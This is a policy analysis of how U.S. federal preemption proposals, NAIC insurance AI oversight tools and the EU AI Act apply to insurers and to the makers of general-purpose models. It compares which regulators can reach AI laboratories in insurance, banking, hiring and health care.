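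The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and an independent) wrote to Congress demanding that it remove the preemption clause, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. By then, Trahan had signaled she would accept changes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

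### The narrower bill of July

The sponsors replied to their critics with a new bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on three subjects, rather than claiming the whole development stage. The subjects are disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and reports of safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. It is close to the trade that Bullock had called reasonable, in which states give up their laws on a subject and Congress regulates it.

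The savings clause covers generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, rules on the use or deployment of AI, laws protecting minors, and states' own purchases of AI. Together with the shorter list of preempted subjects, it addresses most of ARI's complaints about children, workers and civil rights. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers and advocates with improving the bill's first draft.

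The July bill's preemption clause is narrower, but it has no end date, while the June draft's would have expired after three years. A state that identified a new catastrophic risk in 2030 would need Congress to change the law before it could add a disclosure rule. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and sue over violations, but insurance and financial regulators could not. In New York, that role would move from the Department of Financial Services to the attorney general.

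The bill does not mention insurance, and its drafting leaves two doubts about its reach. The first is whether the word "new" covers existing laws such as SB 53. The sponsors meant to displace those laws, but a state could argue that duties already in force when the act passed are not new.

The other concerns incident reports. The heading refers to frontier AI, but the text covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" of any size. A developer includes any company that builds or owns a model for its own internal use, unless it is solely a deployer. An insurer that builds its own pricing model would therefore be a developer, and a commissioner's rule requiring it to report a security breach of the model might fall within the ban. A court would probably limit the clause to catastrophic risks, the subject of the rest of the section, and a state law covering all kinds of data breaches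 would survive as generally applicable. If neither argument worked, the state could invoke the McCarran-Ferguson Act, because the bill doesn't specifically relate to insurance.

### Bias tests for an insurer's vendor

A state that wants a car insurer's pricing model tested for racial bias could write the rule in several ways. The June draft would have treated these versions differently. The July bill would leave them all in place because bias is not one of its three subjects. The table assumes that each model counts as AI under the federal law and that the state puts its rule in an insurance statute.

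| State insurance rule | Development or use under the June draft? | Would the McCarran-Ferguson Act protect it? |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer must test a model it bought | Use | Yes, though the state would not need it |
| The insurer must test a model it built or fine-tuned before first using it | Arguably development | Probably |
| The insurer may buy only models that vendors tested before release | Probably development, if courts look at the rule's effect | Probably |
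| The vendor must test its model before release and file the results with the commissioner | Development | Uncertain, because the rule binds a company that is not an insurer |

The first two rows could describe the same rule applied to different companies. If a vendor has already released the model, a test like New York's happens after deployment, and the June draft would have left the rule in place. If the insurer built the model, the same test happens before deployment and fits the definition of development. A court might avoid this odd result by finding that a rule about insurance pricing does not "specifically" regulate development, whoever built the model.

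The third rule binds only the insurer, but a vendor selling to insurers would have to change how it prepared its product. This resembles California's ban on selling certain meat. A state could reduce the risk by requiring the insurer to test the model's results after buying it and to stop using it if it fails. The insurer would then press its vendor for a better product, without the state telling the vendor how to build one.

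Only the fourth rule directly regulates the vendor, as a vendor registry might. Under *Fabe*, whether the McCarran-Ferguson Act protects a state law depends on the law's purpose. A state would have a good argument for testing a company that sells car insurance scores, because the test protects policyholders from unfair rates. The argument would be much weaker for a laboratory whose general-purpose model an insurer used, because most of the laboratory's customers have nothing to do with insurance and a rule on how it trains its model would affect all of them.

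Even under the July bill, a vendor might challenge the fourth rule. The savings clause protects state rules on the use of AI only if they impose no substantive duties on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release." A requirement that a vendor test for bias would not meet that condition. The bill's ban would still not apply, because it covers only the three listed subjects. But the vendor could argue from the condition that Congress intended more broadly to keep states from regulating developers, and a court could enforce that purpose through implied preemption, as in *Geier*. The argument is weak, because Congress would have listed three subjects instead of banning all state rules on developers, but it might be enough to support a lawsuit.

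### The midterms and a federal floor

None of these proposals came close to passing before the November elections. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working that month on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a modest one on electricity costs, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

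The Democrats then won the midterms. Axios had predicted in June that if they retook the House, the party's own AI framework would probably replace the Obernolte-Trahan deal as the basis for legislation. Unless it passes first, the FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. In November, Trahan proposed a federal floor.

Under a federal floor, California, New York and Illinois could keep any parts of their laws that went further than the federal law. It would also matter much less whether an insurance rule regulated development or use, since a state could do either. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and in his framework he asks for a single national standard that burdens companies as little as possible. A stalemate that leaves the state laws in force seems at least as likely as a floor.

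### When state insurance law could block a federal AI duty

Section 1012(b) protects state insurance law from general federal statutes, whether those statutes remove protections or add them. If Congress set a floor by imposing a new AI duty on all businesses, an insurer might therefore use state insurance law to avoid it. A ban on state laws does not create this problem.

The FRONTIER Act would rarely raise the question, because few insurers will ever train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It could affect an insurer indirectly if the Commerce Department used its proposed emergency power to suspend a model that the insurer relied on to process claims. The insurer might argue that it could no longer meet the state's deadlines for paying claims, but that argument should fail under *Humana v. Forsyth* because its staff could process the claims by other means and obey both laws. The act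 would also let developers redact their public risk reports to comply with state law, which removes one possible source of conflict.

A federal duty to prevent disparate impact would be a much harder case. Suppose Congress required every company that uses AI in important decisions to test for racial disparities and correct them, without mentioning insurance. In Texas, an insurer could rely on *Ojo*. Requiring it to abandon a credit score because of its racial effects would frustrate a choice the state had made, so the duty to correct would probably not apply. The duty to test might survive, because measuring a disparity does not prevent an insurer from using the score.

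In Colorado, the same federal duty would mostly support state policy, and insurers would have to obey it. Even there, a conflict could arise if the federal law prohibited disparities that Colorado allows because they match differences in losses and costs. In a state whose law took no position, an insurer would have no declared policy to invoke, as in the Allstate case. The federal minimum would therefore have gaps in the states that had deliberately chosen weaker protection.

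States could also create new gaps in a federal AI law. Section 1012(b) protects "any law" enacted to regulate the business of insurance and does not require the state law to predate the federal one. After Congress imposed an AI duty, insurers could ask a sympathetic state legislature to pass an insurance statute expressly permitting what the federal law prohibited. Such a statute could cover pricing or claims but not hiring software.

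Congress can prevent this by mentioning insurance explicitly. For example, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act's clause on banks' activities treats "insurance sales, solicitation, and cross marketing" separately from other business (GovInfo). Under *Barnett*, a sentence applying a federal AI duty to insurers would probably be enough.

Insurance regulators may not welcome that sentence. NAIC's *2025 Federal Legislative Priorities* (2025) opposes any federal preemption of state AI protections, and the exemption that the NAIC requested that year would have covered the whole business of insurance. In a federal law that sets minimum standards, such an exemption would preserve Texas's permissive rule as well as Colorado's strict one. To give insurance customers the same minimum protection as borrowers and tenants, Congress would have to apply the federal duty to insurers by name and let states adopt stricter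 insurance rules.

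## 2025 to 2026: insurance regulators try to reach the makers of general-purpose models

State insurance commissioners have broad power over insurers but very little over the companies that build the models insurers use. In 2025 and 2026 the NAIC worked on this problem by developing a standard set of AI questions for examiners to ask insurers and a registry for outside suppliers of data and models. Both are better suited to a firm that sells credit scores to car insurers than to a laboratory that sells a language model to all kinds of customers.

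### The examination tool

The questions make up the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which the NAIC called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool until the summer of 2026. Examiners can add it to their existing reviews of insurers' finances and treatment of customers. Version 5.0, which appears in the meeting papers of NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), has four parts called exhibits.

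In Exhibit A, an insurer counts its AI systems in 13 areas of work, from marketing to reinsurance. It also counts the models that directly affect consumers and those that materially affect its finances. It divides each count into generalized linear models, generative or agentic models, and everything else. Agentic systems carry out a series of steps with little human input. Exhibit B covers how the company governs AI, including how it tests vendors' systems, whether a person stays involved in decisions about consumers, and whether it cut staff when it introduced a system. Exhibit C has 15 questions for the insurer to answer about each high-risk model, such as who supplied it, whether the insurer can modify it, and when anyone last tested it. Exhibit D lists two dozen types of data, including aerial images, criminal convictions, and voice analysis. The insurer names the source of each type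 it uses.

A regulator may stop after Exhibit A if the answers show little risk, and those answers depend on how the insurer classifies its models. Each insurer sets its own criteria for high risk, and a model has a direct consumer impact only if it makes a decision or suggests one. Suppose an adjuster relies on a language model to summarize claim files, and a summary leaves out a doctor's letter. The claimant might lose money, but the insurer could report that the model only provides information and leave it out of the count of models with a direct consumer impact.

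Twelve states tried the tool from March to September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. Uses ranged from formal examinations of insurers' finances and market conduct to general inquiries, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). In December 2025, Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, said that ten insurers would take part (Hilton, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Hilton also reported heavy criticism from trade groups.

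California, Colorado and Florida joined the pilot although none of them has adopted the NAIC's bulletin on AI. A state can use the tool under its existing examination powers, so the tool might spread to other states that have not adopted the bulletin.

The NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* lists several changes that staff made after the pilot. Companies had often received several exhibits at once, so the new version gives an example of when a regulator should ask for less. Generalized linear models now have their own columns, so an examiner can see when an insurer's "AI" is mostly conventional statistics. The NAIC's earlier surveys of life and health insurers had mixed the two. Staff also added a definition of agentic AI, an explicit request for a model inventory, and a question about how the insurer governs, tests and monitors vendors' systems. In September, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer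 AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the NAIC was broadening the pilot's scope.

The NAIC scheduled a 30-day comment period on version 5.0 for September, a 14-day period on version 6.0 for October, and a vote on version 7.0 at its autumn national meeting. Adoption would not bind anyone, since the exhibits are optional for states and, according to the text, are not intended to create new requirements for insurers' AI programs. However, a company with no written program would have to report that on the form.

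The tool also collects information only from insurers. An insurer that licenses a laboratory's language model can report the name and version, but it usually cannot describe the model's training data, which Exhibit D covers. An examiner would learn how little the insurer knows and would have nobody else to ask. The registry was supposed to give regulators another source for that information.

### From a required registry to a voluntary one

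Regulators from Colorado, Florida, Iowa, Pennsylvania and Vermont wrote the first draft of the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), according to minutes published by the NAIC (2025). The draft, which appeared in December 2025, would require a vendor to register before any insurer could use its models or data in work that directly affects consumers. The vendor would describe its ownership and testing methods, and agree to provide documentation, bias tests and change logs on request.

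The draft drew comment letters in February 2026. One letter, in a collection from the NAIC (2026), favored identifying vendors that follow certain best practices while leaving insurers accountable for compliance, as they already are. The letter argued that this would help keep insurance affordable and innovative. This concern was reasonable, since a compulsory registry could deprive an insurer of a model it had tested carefully, only because the vendor declined to register. By March the drafters were considering a narrower trigger for registration, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026).

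The second draft, the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), came out in July. The NAIC describes it as the first phase of a broader framework.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Required before insurers may use a vendor's models or data | Voluntary, in a registry that the NAIC hosts |
| Types of insurance | All | Property and casualty, such as car and home |
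| Insurers' work covered | Pricing, underwriting, claims, utilization review, marketing, fraud detection | Pricing and underwriting |
| Review of a model | State may demand a filing, then approve, approve conditionally or disapprove | Through the insurer's own filing, or a separate one by the vendor if the regulator prefers |
| Yearly sign-off by a senior person at the vendor | The governance program works and complies with insurance law | The program works, and the models and data comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them |
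| If the vendor withholds information | State may bar insurers from using the model | State may bar insurers from using the model or data |

The July draft makes the registry voluntary, but it hardly changes what regulators can do when an insurer uses a vendor's model to set prices. They can still request details about the model and forbid insurers to use it if the vendor refuses to provide them. Alston & Bird noted that the registry is not a licensing regime but signals more attention to vendors. The draft leaves each state's filing requirements as they are, so its effect would vary from state to state.

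Confidentiality is another weak point, because vendors fear that public records requests will expose their trade secrets. The NAIC is not subject to any state's open records law, and it promises to share confidential material only with states that can keep it confidential, so some states might have to change their statutes before they could see it.

The larger loss was in scope, because the July draft leaves out claims and health insurance. That excludes much of the work that suits a language model, which is mostly reading and summarizing documents. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told the NAIC's working group in August that insurers usually describe two uses: turning unstructured documents into data for underwriting, and summarizing claims for adjusters. The July draft might cover the first use in property and casualty insurance, but not the second.

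### Whether a language model would have to be registered

Under the December draft, a laboratory that sold its model directly to an insurer for handling claims would probably have had to register, because the draft covered any organization that "engages with an insurer" to provide models or their outputs for claims and the other listed functions. If an insurer instead bought a general subscription and later used it on claims, the laboratory could have argued that it never provided the model for that purpose.

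Often a software company builds a claims tool on the laboratory's model and sells the tool to insurers. In that case the software company would have registered, but the laboratory would not, because it did not deal with any insurer. Yet only the laboratory could explain how it trained the model.

The July draft defines a pricing model as one "constructed for the purposes of developing rates, premiums, or rating factors," and an underwriting model as one designed to guide an insurer's decisions on which risks to accept. No general-purpose model meets either definition when it is released. A version that a vendor adapts for home insurance would meet them, so the vendor would have reason to register.

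The draft defines data more broadly, including the output of other models that outside firms supply. A home insurer might have a language model read inspection reports and rate each roof from one to five, then feed the ratings into its pricing formula. The ratings are arguably data from an outside source, which would make the laboratory that built the model a data vendor. But the draft excludes data from licensed insurers, and the laboratory could reply that the insurer produced the ratings itself, with its own instructions and reports.

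If the laboratory did count as a vendor, it would have little reason to register. A senior leader would have to attest each year that the data complied with insurance law in every state where insurers used it, and nobody at a laboratory could honestly sign that because compliance depends on what each insurer does with the ratings. A state could respond by forbidding insurers to use the model in pricing. That threat works much better against a company that sells only to insurers than against a laboratory with millions of other customers, which would be hurt less by the ban than the insurers themselves.

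The current draft would not require makers of general-purpose models to register. A state could require them to register only by passing its own law.

### Whether a rule for model vendors regulates the business of insurance

If Congress then barred state AI laws in general terms, the state would need the McCarran-Ferguson Act to save its vendor law, and lawyers could argue either side of whether the Act does so.

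The state would begin with *Fabe* and the purpose of its law, which is to help a commissioner check that premiums are fair. States have also long licensed firms that are not insurers, and the December draft's list of licensed businesses includes agents, rating organizations and outside claims administrators. In *SEC v. National Securities* (1969), the Supreme Court counted the licensing of agents as part of the business of insurance. A company whose model sets the premium arguably affects the customer's treatment more than the agent who sells the policy does.

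The vendor would cite *Royal Drug*, which held that an insurer's contracts with outside pharmacies were not the "business of insurance." It could also quote the July draft, under whose definitions a vendor "does not itself assume the insurance risk." That would help under the first *Pireno* factor, which concerns risk spreading. But *Pireno* classifies private conduct, and insurance agents bear no insurance risk either, so the vendor's lack of risk should not decide a case about state law.

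A laboratory's better argument is still that such a law would govern its product for every customer, including those that are not insurers. A court might uphold only part of the law, as in *Fabe*. It could accept a requirement for tests of how the model treats insurance applicants and reject requirements about the laboratory's ownership and corporate governance or the model's general training. The rejected parts would also lose the Act's protection against a Commerce Clause challenge.

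A state could avoid most of this trouble by placing the duty on insurers. Its law could forbid them to use a model in pricing or claims unless the supplier had given the commissioner certain documents. Because the rule would bind only companies the state already licenses and would concern how they treat their customers, the Act would protect it about as strongly as it protects Colorado's regulation. A laboratory would have to produce the documents only if it wanted insurers to use its model for these purposes.

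### One model in five uses

Outside insurance, different officials with different powers oversee the same model. Suppose a laboratory releases an update that makes its language model treat statements in imperfect English as less credible. A car insurer uses the model to assess claims, and a claims administrator uses it to review treatment requests for an employer's self-funded health plan. A bank uses it to judge loan applications, a retailer uses it to rank job applicants, and millions of people use it directly as a chatbot.

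An insurance commissioner has more power over the insurer using a general-purpose model than over the laboratory that made it. The commissioner can pull the insurer's claim files, require it to explain its payments, and order it to stop using the model. In many states, examination laws based on an NAIC model law also let the commissioner subpoena any person on a matter relevant to an examination. A laboratory in another state could resist, and the commissioner might need a court there to enforce the subpoena.

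ERISA leaves self-funded plans to the Labor Department, which has no specific rule on AI in these reviews but can investigate. In *Walsh v. Alight Solutions* (2022), the Seventh Circuit enforced a department subpoena against a company that kept records for benefit plans. The court rejected the company's argument that the department could not investigate it because it was not a fiduciary, meaning a party with a legal duty to act in the workers' interest. By the court's reasoning, an AI laboratory might also have to produce records, although it would be one step further from the plan.

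Bank regulators have the firmest statutory power over suppliers. Under the Bank Service Company Act, when a bank hires another company to perform certain services, such as data processing, the regulator may examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. An AI laboratory could dispute whether selling access to a general model counts as performing a service for the bank. The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supervise companies that provide material services to lenders, but it excludes "a support service of a type provided to businesses generally," and a laboratory would surely claim that exclusion.

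In hiring, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, which covers employers, employment agencies and unions. It usually acts on complaints, but rejected applicants rarely know that software made the choice. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job seeker went further and sued a company whose software screens applicants for many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the company acted as the employers' agent. That theory depends on employers having handed over part of the hiring decision, so it would reach the maker of a screening tool more easily than the laboratory whose model ran inside it.

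The laboratory deals with the public only through its chatbot, where consumer protection law applies to it directly. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Federal Trade Commission order companies to file reports on their practices without suspecting a violation. In September 2025 the commission used this power to order seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to report how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. States can also sue. Rohit Chopra, who heads California's consumer agency, said that AI companies violating state rules would end up in court (Schroeder 2026, *California Consumer Watchdog Chief Says AI Companies That Violate State Rules Will*).

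| Use of the model | Main overseer | What the overseer can demand of the laboratory | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car insurance claims | State insurance commissioner | Documents, by subpoena during an examination in many states | Hard to enforce against a company in another state |
| Self-funded plan's reviews | Labor Department | Documents, by subpoena in an investigation | No specific rule on AI, and usually no review until after denials |
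| Bank lending | Federal bank regulators | Examination of services performed for the bank | Unclear whether a general-purpose model is such a service |
| Hiring | EEOC | Evidence relevant to a charge of discrimination | Usually depends on a complaint from an applicant |
| Consumer chatbot | FTC and state attorneys general | Reports from the FTC's targets, without suspicion of a violation | Nobody reviews the chatbot before release |

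Each overseer could find part of the harm, but none is likely to see all of it. Congress amended the FTC Act in 1980 so that the commission may study the business of insurance only when a congressional commerce committee asks. The FTC could therefore order a report on the laboratory's chatbot but would need a committee's request to study the same model's effect on insurance claims.

Federal enforcement also depends on whether the harm was intentional. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact. Bias from a careless update would usually lead to that kind of case, so the bank and the retailer would face less pressure over it from federal agencies than a Colorado insurer would from its commissioner.

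### How bank and medical device regulators treat suppliers

Bank regulators faced the problem of suppliers that know more than their customers before the NAIC did. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on model risk that shaped bank practice for more than a decade. A bank had to validate a vendor's model much as it validated its own, by checking the model's design, monitoring its performance over time, and comparing its predictions with what later happened. If the vendor withheld technical details as proprietary, the bank was to rely more on testing how changes to the inputs affected the outputs, and on comparisons with other models. It was also supposed to have a plan in case the vendor stopped supporting the model.

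These methods suit a credit score, which predicts something the bank can later measure. They are harder to apply to a language model that summarizes a loan file, because a summary has no single correct version and the model can give different answers to the same question. But much of the 2011 approach still works without the supplier's help. A bank could submit the same application in fluent and imperfect English and compare the results. An insurer could run the same test, and the NAIC could add it to its supplement without waiting for a registry.

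The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a product's intended use to decide whether it is a medical device. A language model sold for general purposes is not one, but a tool that uses the model to diagnose disease usually is. The tool's maker must show the FDA that the tool is safe and effective. The FDA's quality rules do not bind companies that only make components, and a laboratory whose model is part of the tool resembles such a company. But the agency can keep the tool off the market if its maker cannot supply enough evidence about the model, so the laboratory may have to help its customer or lose the sale. The December draft would have given insurance commissioners a similar power.

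The FDA also deals with updates more directly. In 2022 Congress let device makers submit a plan for future changes along with the device, then make those changes without applying again. The maker of a tool built on someone else's language model can plan only for changes it controls, though it could keep using one fixed version of the model until the model's developer retired that version. In November 2024 the FDA convened its outside advisers to discuss how to evaluate devices that use generative AI.

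None of this covers the insurance examples. A tool that reads X-rays may need FDA review, but software that decides whether a plan will pay for treatment does not, because it is not meant to diagnose or treat anyone. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress also removed much administrative health software from the FDA's authority, including programs that help health care facilities process claims or determine eligibility for benefits.

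### What no sector regulator asks

An insurance examiner checking whether a model treats claimants fairly has no reason to ask whether it could help someone attack a power grid, and neither does a bank examiner or the EEOC. Dangerous capabilities are properties of the model itself, and the state laws on frontier developers are the main American rules that address them. If Congress overrode those laws without enacting an equivalent, no sector regulator would be in a position to oversee those capabilities.

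The way a customer deploys a model can change what it is capable of, which blurs this division. Imsirovic described to the NAIC a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which researchers gave models ten times as much computing budget for multistep cyberattacks. Performance rose 59 percent with no retraining. The institute also examined more than 177,000 tools built for AI agents. Tools that act on outside systems, instead of only reading them, grew from about a quarter of use to 65 percent in 16 months. The number of servers able to make payments rose from about 46 to more than 1,200 in a year. An insurer could therefore keep a model that its commissioner had examined, give it permission to pay claims, and create a risk that nobody had reviewed.

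Imsirovic also said that most insurers were still trying out agentic systems, usually for low-stakes work. Regulators have begun to prepare anyway. *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the state proposed that insurers continually test the AI they use in underwriting and claims and have a way to halt its unauthorized actions.

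Continuous testing would also partly solve the problem of updates. The December draft required vendors to notify regulators of material changes to a model, but the July draft requires this only of vendors that choose to register. An insurer using any other vendor depends on its contract for notice, and Imsirovic observed that the rights to test a vendor's system and to receive notice of updates can be hard to obtain. An insurer that ran the English-language test every week could catch the flawed update without notice, but it would catch only the flaws it tested for, while the laboratory would know what it had changed.

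Failures that hit many companies at once are the hardest to see from inside one industry. Imsirovic warned that each insurer may notice only its own reliance on a vendor while many share the same one. *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, an Insurance Journal report from November 2026, describes a new rule that requires insurers to assess how AI and other risks could affect their finances. Each insurer will judge its own position, so it may miss the risk that a failed model it could easily replace alone might be hard to replace if every competitor needed a replacement the same week.

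The NAIC could assemble more complete information about which insurers use which vendors' models. Exhibit C identifies the vendor and version of every high-risk model it covers, and the registry would record which insurers had bought from which vendors. But the exhibits go to individual states under confidentiality rules, and the registry would not cover claims or, in most cases, the makers of general-purpose models. Someone would have to combine the answers and then compare them with the banks' answers.

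The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created in 2010, is the natural place for that comparison because its members include federal financial regulators and a state insurance commissioner. It can study shared dependence on one supplier and recommend action, but it cannot place an AI laboratory under Federal Reserve supervision because that power covers only companies engaged mainly in financial activities. No employment or health plan regulator belongs to the council, so it would probably miss the retailer and the claims administrator in the example.

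### What sector regulators do well

Sector regulators still have a strong case for jurisdiction when a model harms an identifiable person. An insurance examiner knows what a properly paid claim looks like and can compare a company's files with the policy and the law. The AI laboratory's own tests would not show that a particular claimant was underpaid by $2,000.

Insurance regulators also have powers that already work. The pilot needed no new statute and began in the same year that Congress debated a national framework but did not pass one. Much of the insurance tool is about the insurer's own management, which is where Imsirovic thought companies most needed to improve. He said that too many had added AI tools without redesigning the work around them. A commissioner can correct that without knowing how the laboratory trained its model.

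Regulators have a mixed record on speed. The NAIC adopted its bulletin in 2023, began the pilot in 2026, and planned to adopt the final tool in late 2026. Over the same year, the vendor framework weakened from a requirement for every vendor to a voluntary arrangement that only some were invited to join. Voluntary cooperation may be enough for firms that depend on insurers' business, but it gives regulators the least leverage over the AI laboratories, which have the least to lose by refusing.

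Regulators' powers over suppliers also differ for reasons that have little to do with risk. In a 2025 report on AI in financial services, the GAO noted that the National Credit Union Administration, unlike the bank regulators, cannot examine the technology companies that serve the institutions it oversees. The GAO had urged Congress a decade earlier to close that gap. If the bank in the example were a credit union using the same model on the same loan application, its federal regulator would have no authority to examine the laboratory's work.

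## 2021 to 2026: what the European Union and Britain show about sector-by-sector regulation

American insurance commissioners can question an insurer about a general-purpose model but can rarely question the model's maker. The European Union and Britain have the same difficulty. The EU responded with one AI law for every industry, while Britain left AI to its existing regulators. The two approaches are more alike in practice, because the EU still leaves most insurance AI to insurance supervisors and Britain is now seeking some power over the makers of models.

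### How the EU's AI Act connects models to uses

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its uses. Its list of high-risk uses did not include insurance, and it had no rules for general-purpose models. Member states and the European Parliament added both insurance and rules for these models during the negotiations, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made the model rules more urgent. The legislators' decision to add rules for models is some evidence that regulating by use is not enough, though it reflected fears rather than measured harm.

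The final Act took effect in stages from August 2024. Under its first layer, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training data, and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk." That is a tenth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

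The second layer covers high-risk uses. The only one specific to insurance is assessing and pricing the risk of individual customers in life and health insurance. Whoever supplies such a system must check its training data for bias, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it complies with the Act before selling it. An insurer that uses the system must monitor it, tell applicants about it, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

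If a software company builds a health insurance pricing tool on a laboratory's language model, the EU's AI Act requires the laboratory to give the software company documentation, the software company to give the insurer a system that meets the high-risk rules, and the insurer to oversee the tool and notify applicants. If the insurer instead priced health policies with an ordinary chatbot subscription, the Act would treat it as the supplier of a high-risk system and give it the supplier's duties as well. The Act therefore always makes somebody responsible for a high-risk use. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 is less certain to do so, because it does not cover unwitting suppliers. Even in Europe, the laboratory can avoid having to help the insurer by stating that customers may not use its product for high-risk purposes.

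Under the Act, a national supervisor investigating a high-risk system can also ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model that it needs but cannot get itself. The Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. An American insurance commissioner has no federal office to ask and would have to rely on a subpoena.

That route is open only for high-risk uses. In the earlier example, a careless update made a language model treat statements in imperfect English as less credible. A European supervisor could ask the AI Office about the update if an insurer used the model to price health policies, but not if the insurer used it to assess car claims, because claims are not on the high-risk list. The AI Office might not be looking for the flaw either, because the code of practice that developers can follow to meet the systemic-risk duties concentrates on weapons,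 cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Both layers can therefore miss a flaw that is too ordinary for the first and affects a use outside the second.

### Where insurance supervisors fit

By default, the Act makes a country's financial supervisor the enforcer when an insurer uses a high-risk system in its insurance business. The insurer's hiring software is also high-risk, but a different authority generally oversees it. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 makes the same distinction. To limit duplication, the Act lets financial firms meet some of its quality management and record-keeping requirements through the governance rules they already follow.

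For the rest of insurance, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA 2025) issued an opinion that explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. Under its risk-based approach, insurers need stronger controls where a system could do more harm. The opinion adds no new rules, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), and relies on EU laws about insurers' solvency and governance, insurance sales, digital resilience and data protection. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* explains that it covers intermediaries as well as insurers. The opinion closely resembles the NAIC's bulletin in form and purpose, which suggests that a general AI law does not remove the need for such guidance.

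| Insurer's use of AI | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main rules | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing life or health policies | Yes | AI Act, alongside insurance law | High-risk duties from December 2, 2027 |
| Pricing car or home policies | No | Insurance law, as EIOPA interprets it | Now |
| Deciding claims | No | Insurance law and data protection law | Now |
| Screening job applicants | Yes | AI Act and employment law | High-risk duties from December 2, 2027 |

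The table shows that the EU's strictest rules do not cover car insurance pricing or claim denials, which Colorado and California chose to regulate by name. Even a health insurance pricing model falls outside those rules if it does not meet the Act's definition of AI. That definition, quoted in Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Act and Insurance Sector Overview*, depends on whether a system "infers" from its inputs how to produce outputs. Insurers that price with generalized linear models have a reason to argue that their models do not. The Commission was still drafting guidelines on which systems count as high-risk when Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* described them this summer.

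Europe's General Data Protection Regulation partly covers insurance claims, because it restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. It can also apply to vendors. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit bureau SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it calculated a score on which lenders relied heavily. A firm that sells scores to insurers could face the same argument. American insurance rules regulate such a firm mostly through the insurers that buy from it.

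### The 2026 delay and the evidence of duplication

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems, which include life and health pricing, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, so an insurer could keep using an older pricing model for years. Evidence on whether the high-risk rules protect insurance customers will therefore not exist before 2028.

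The amendments aimed to simplify the Act, cut its burden and deal with problems in applying it, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Duplication was part of the case for them, but the most pressing problem was that the technical standards companies needed were late and some governments had not yet named their enforcers. Critics who complained of overlap often relied on counts of laws and regulators. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, for example, cited about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. These figures, like the 1,000 state AI bills cited by supporters of the American moratorium, do not show that any firm had to do the same thing twice.

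The evidence of duplication was stronger in manufacturing than in finance. Makers of machinery and medical devices already had to pass a safety assessment under product law and faced a second set of requirements for the AI inside. The final text treated machinery separately and created a relief mechanism for particular sectors, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) sets out. In finance, the European Banking Authority compared the Act with banking and payments law in 2025 and found no significant contradictions, although banks would have to do some work to combine the two. Credit scoring is the use on the high-risk list most similar to insurance pricing, so insurers probably also face extra work rather than conflicting requirements.

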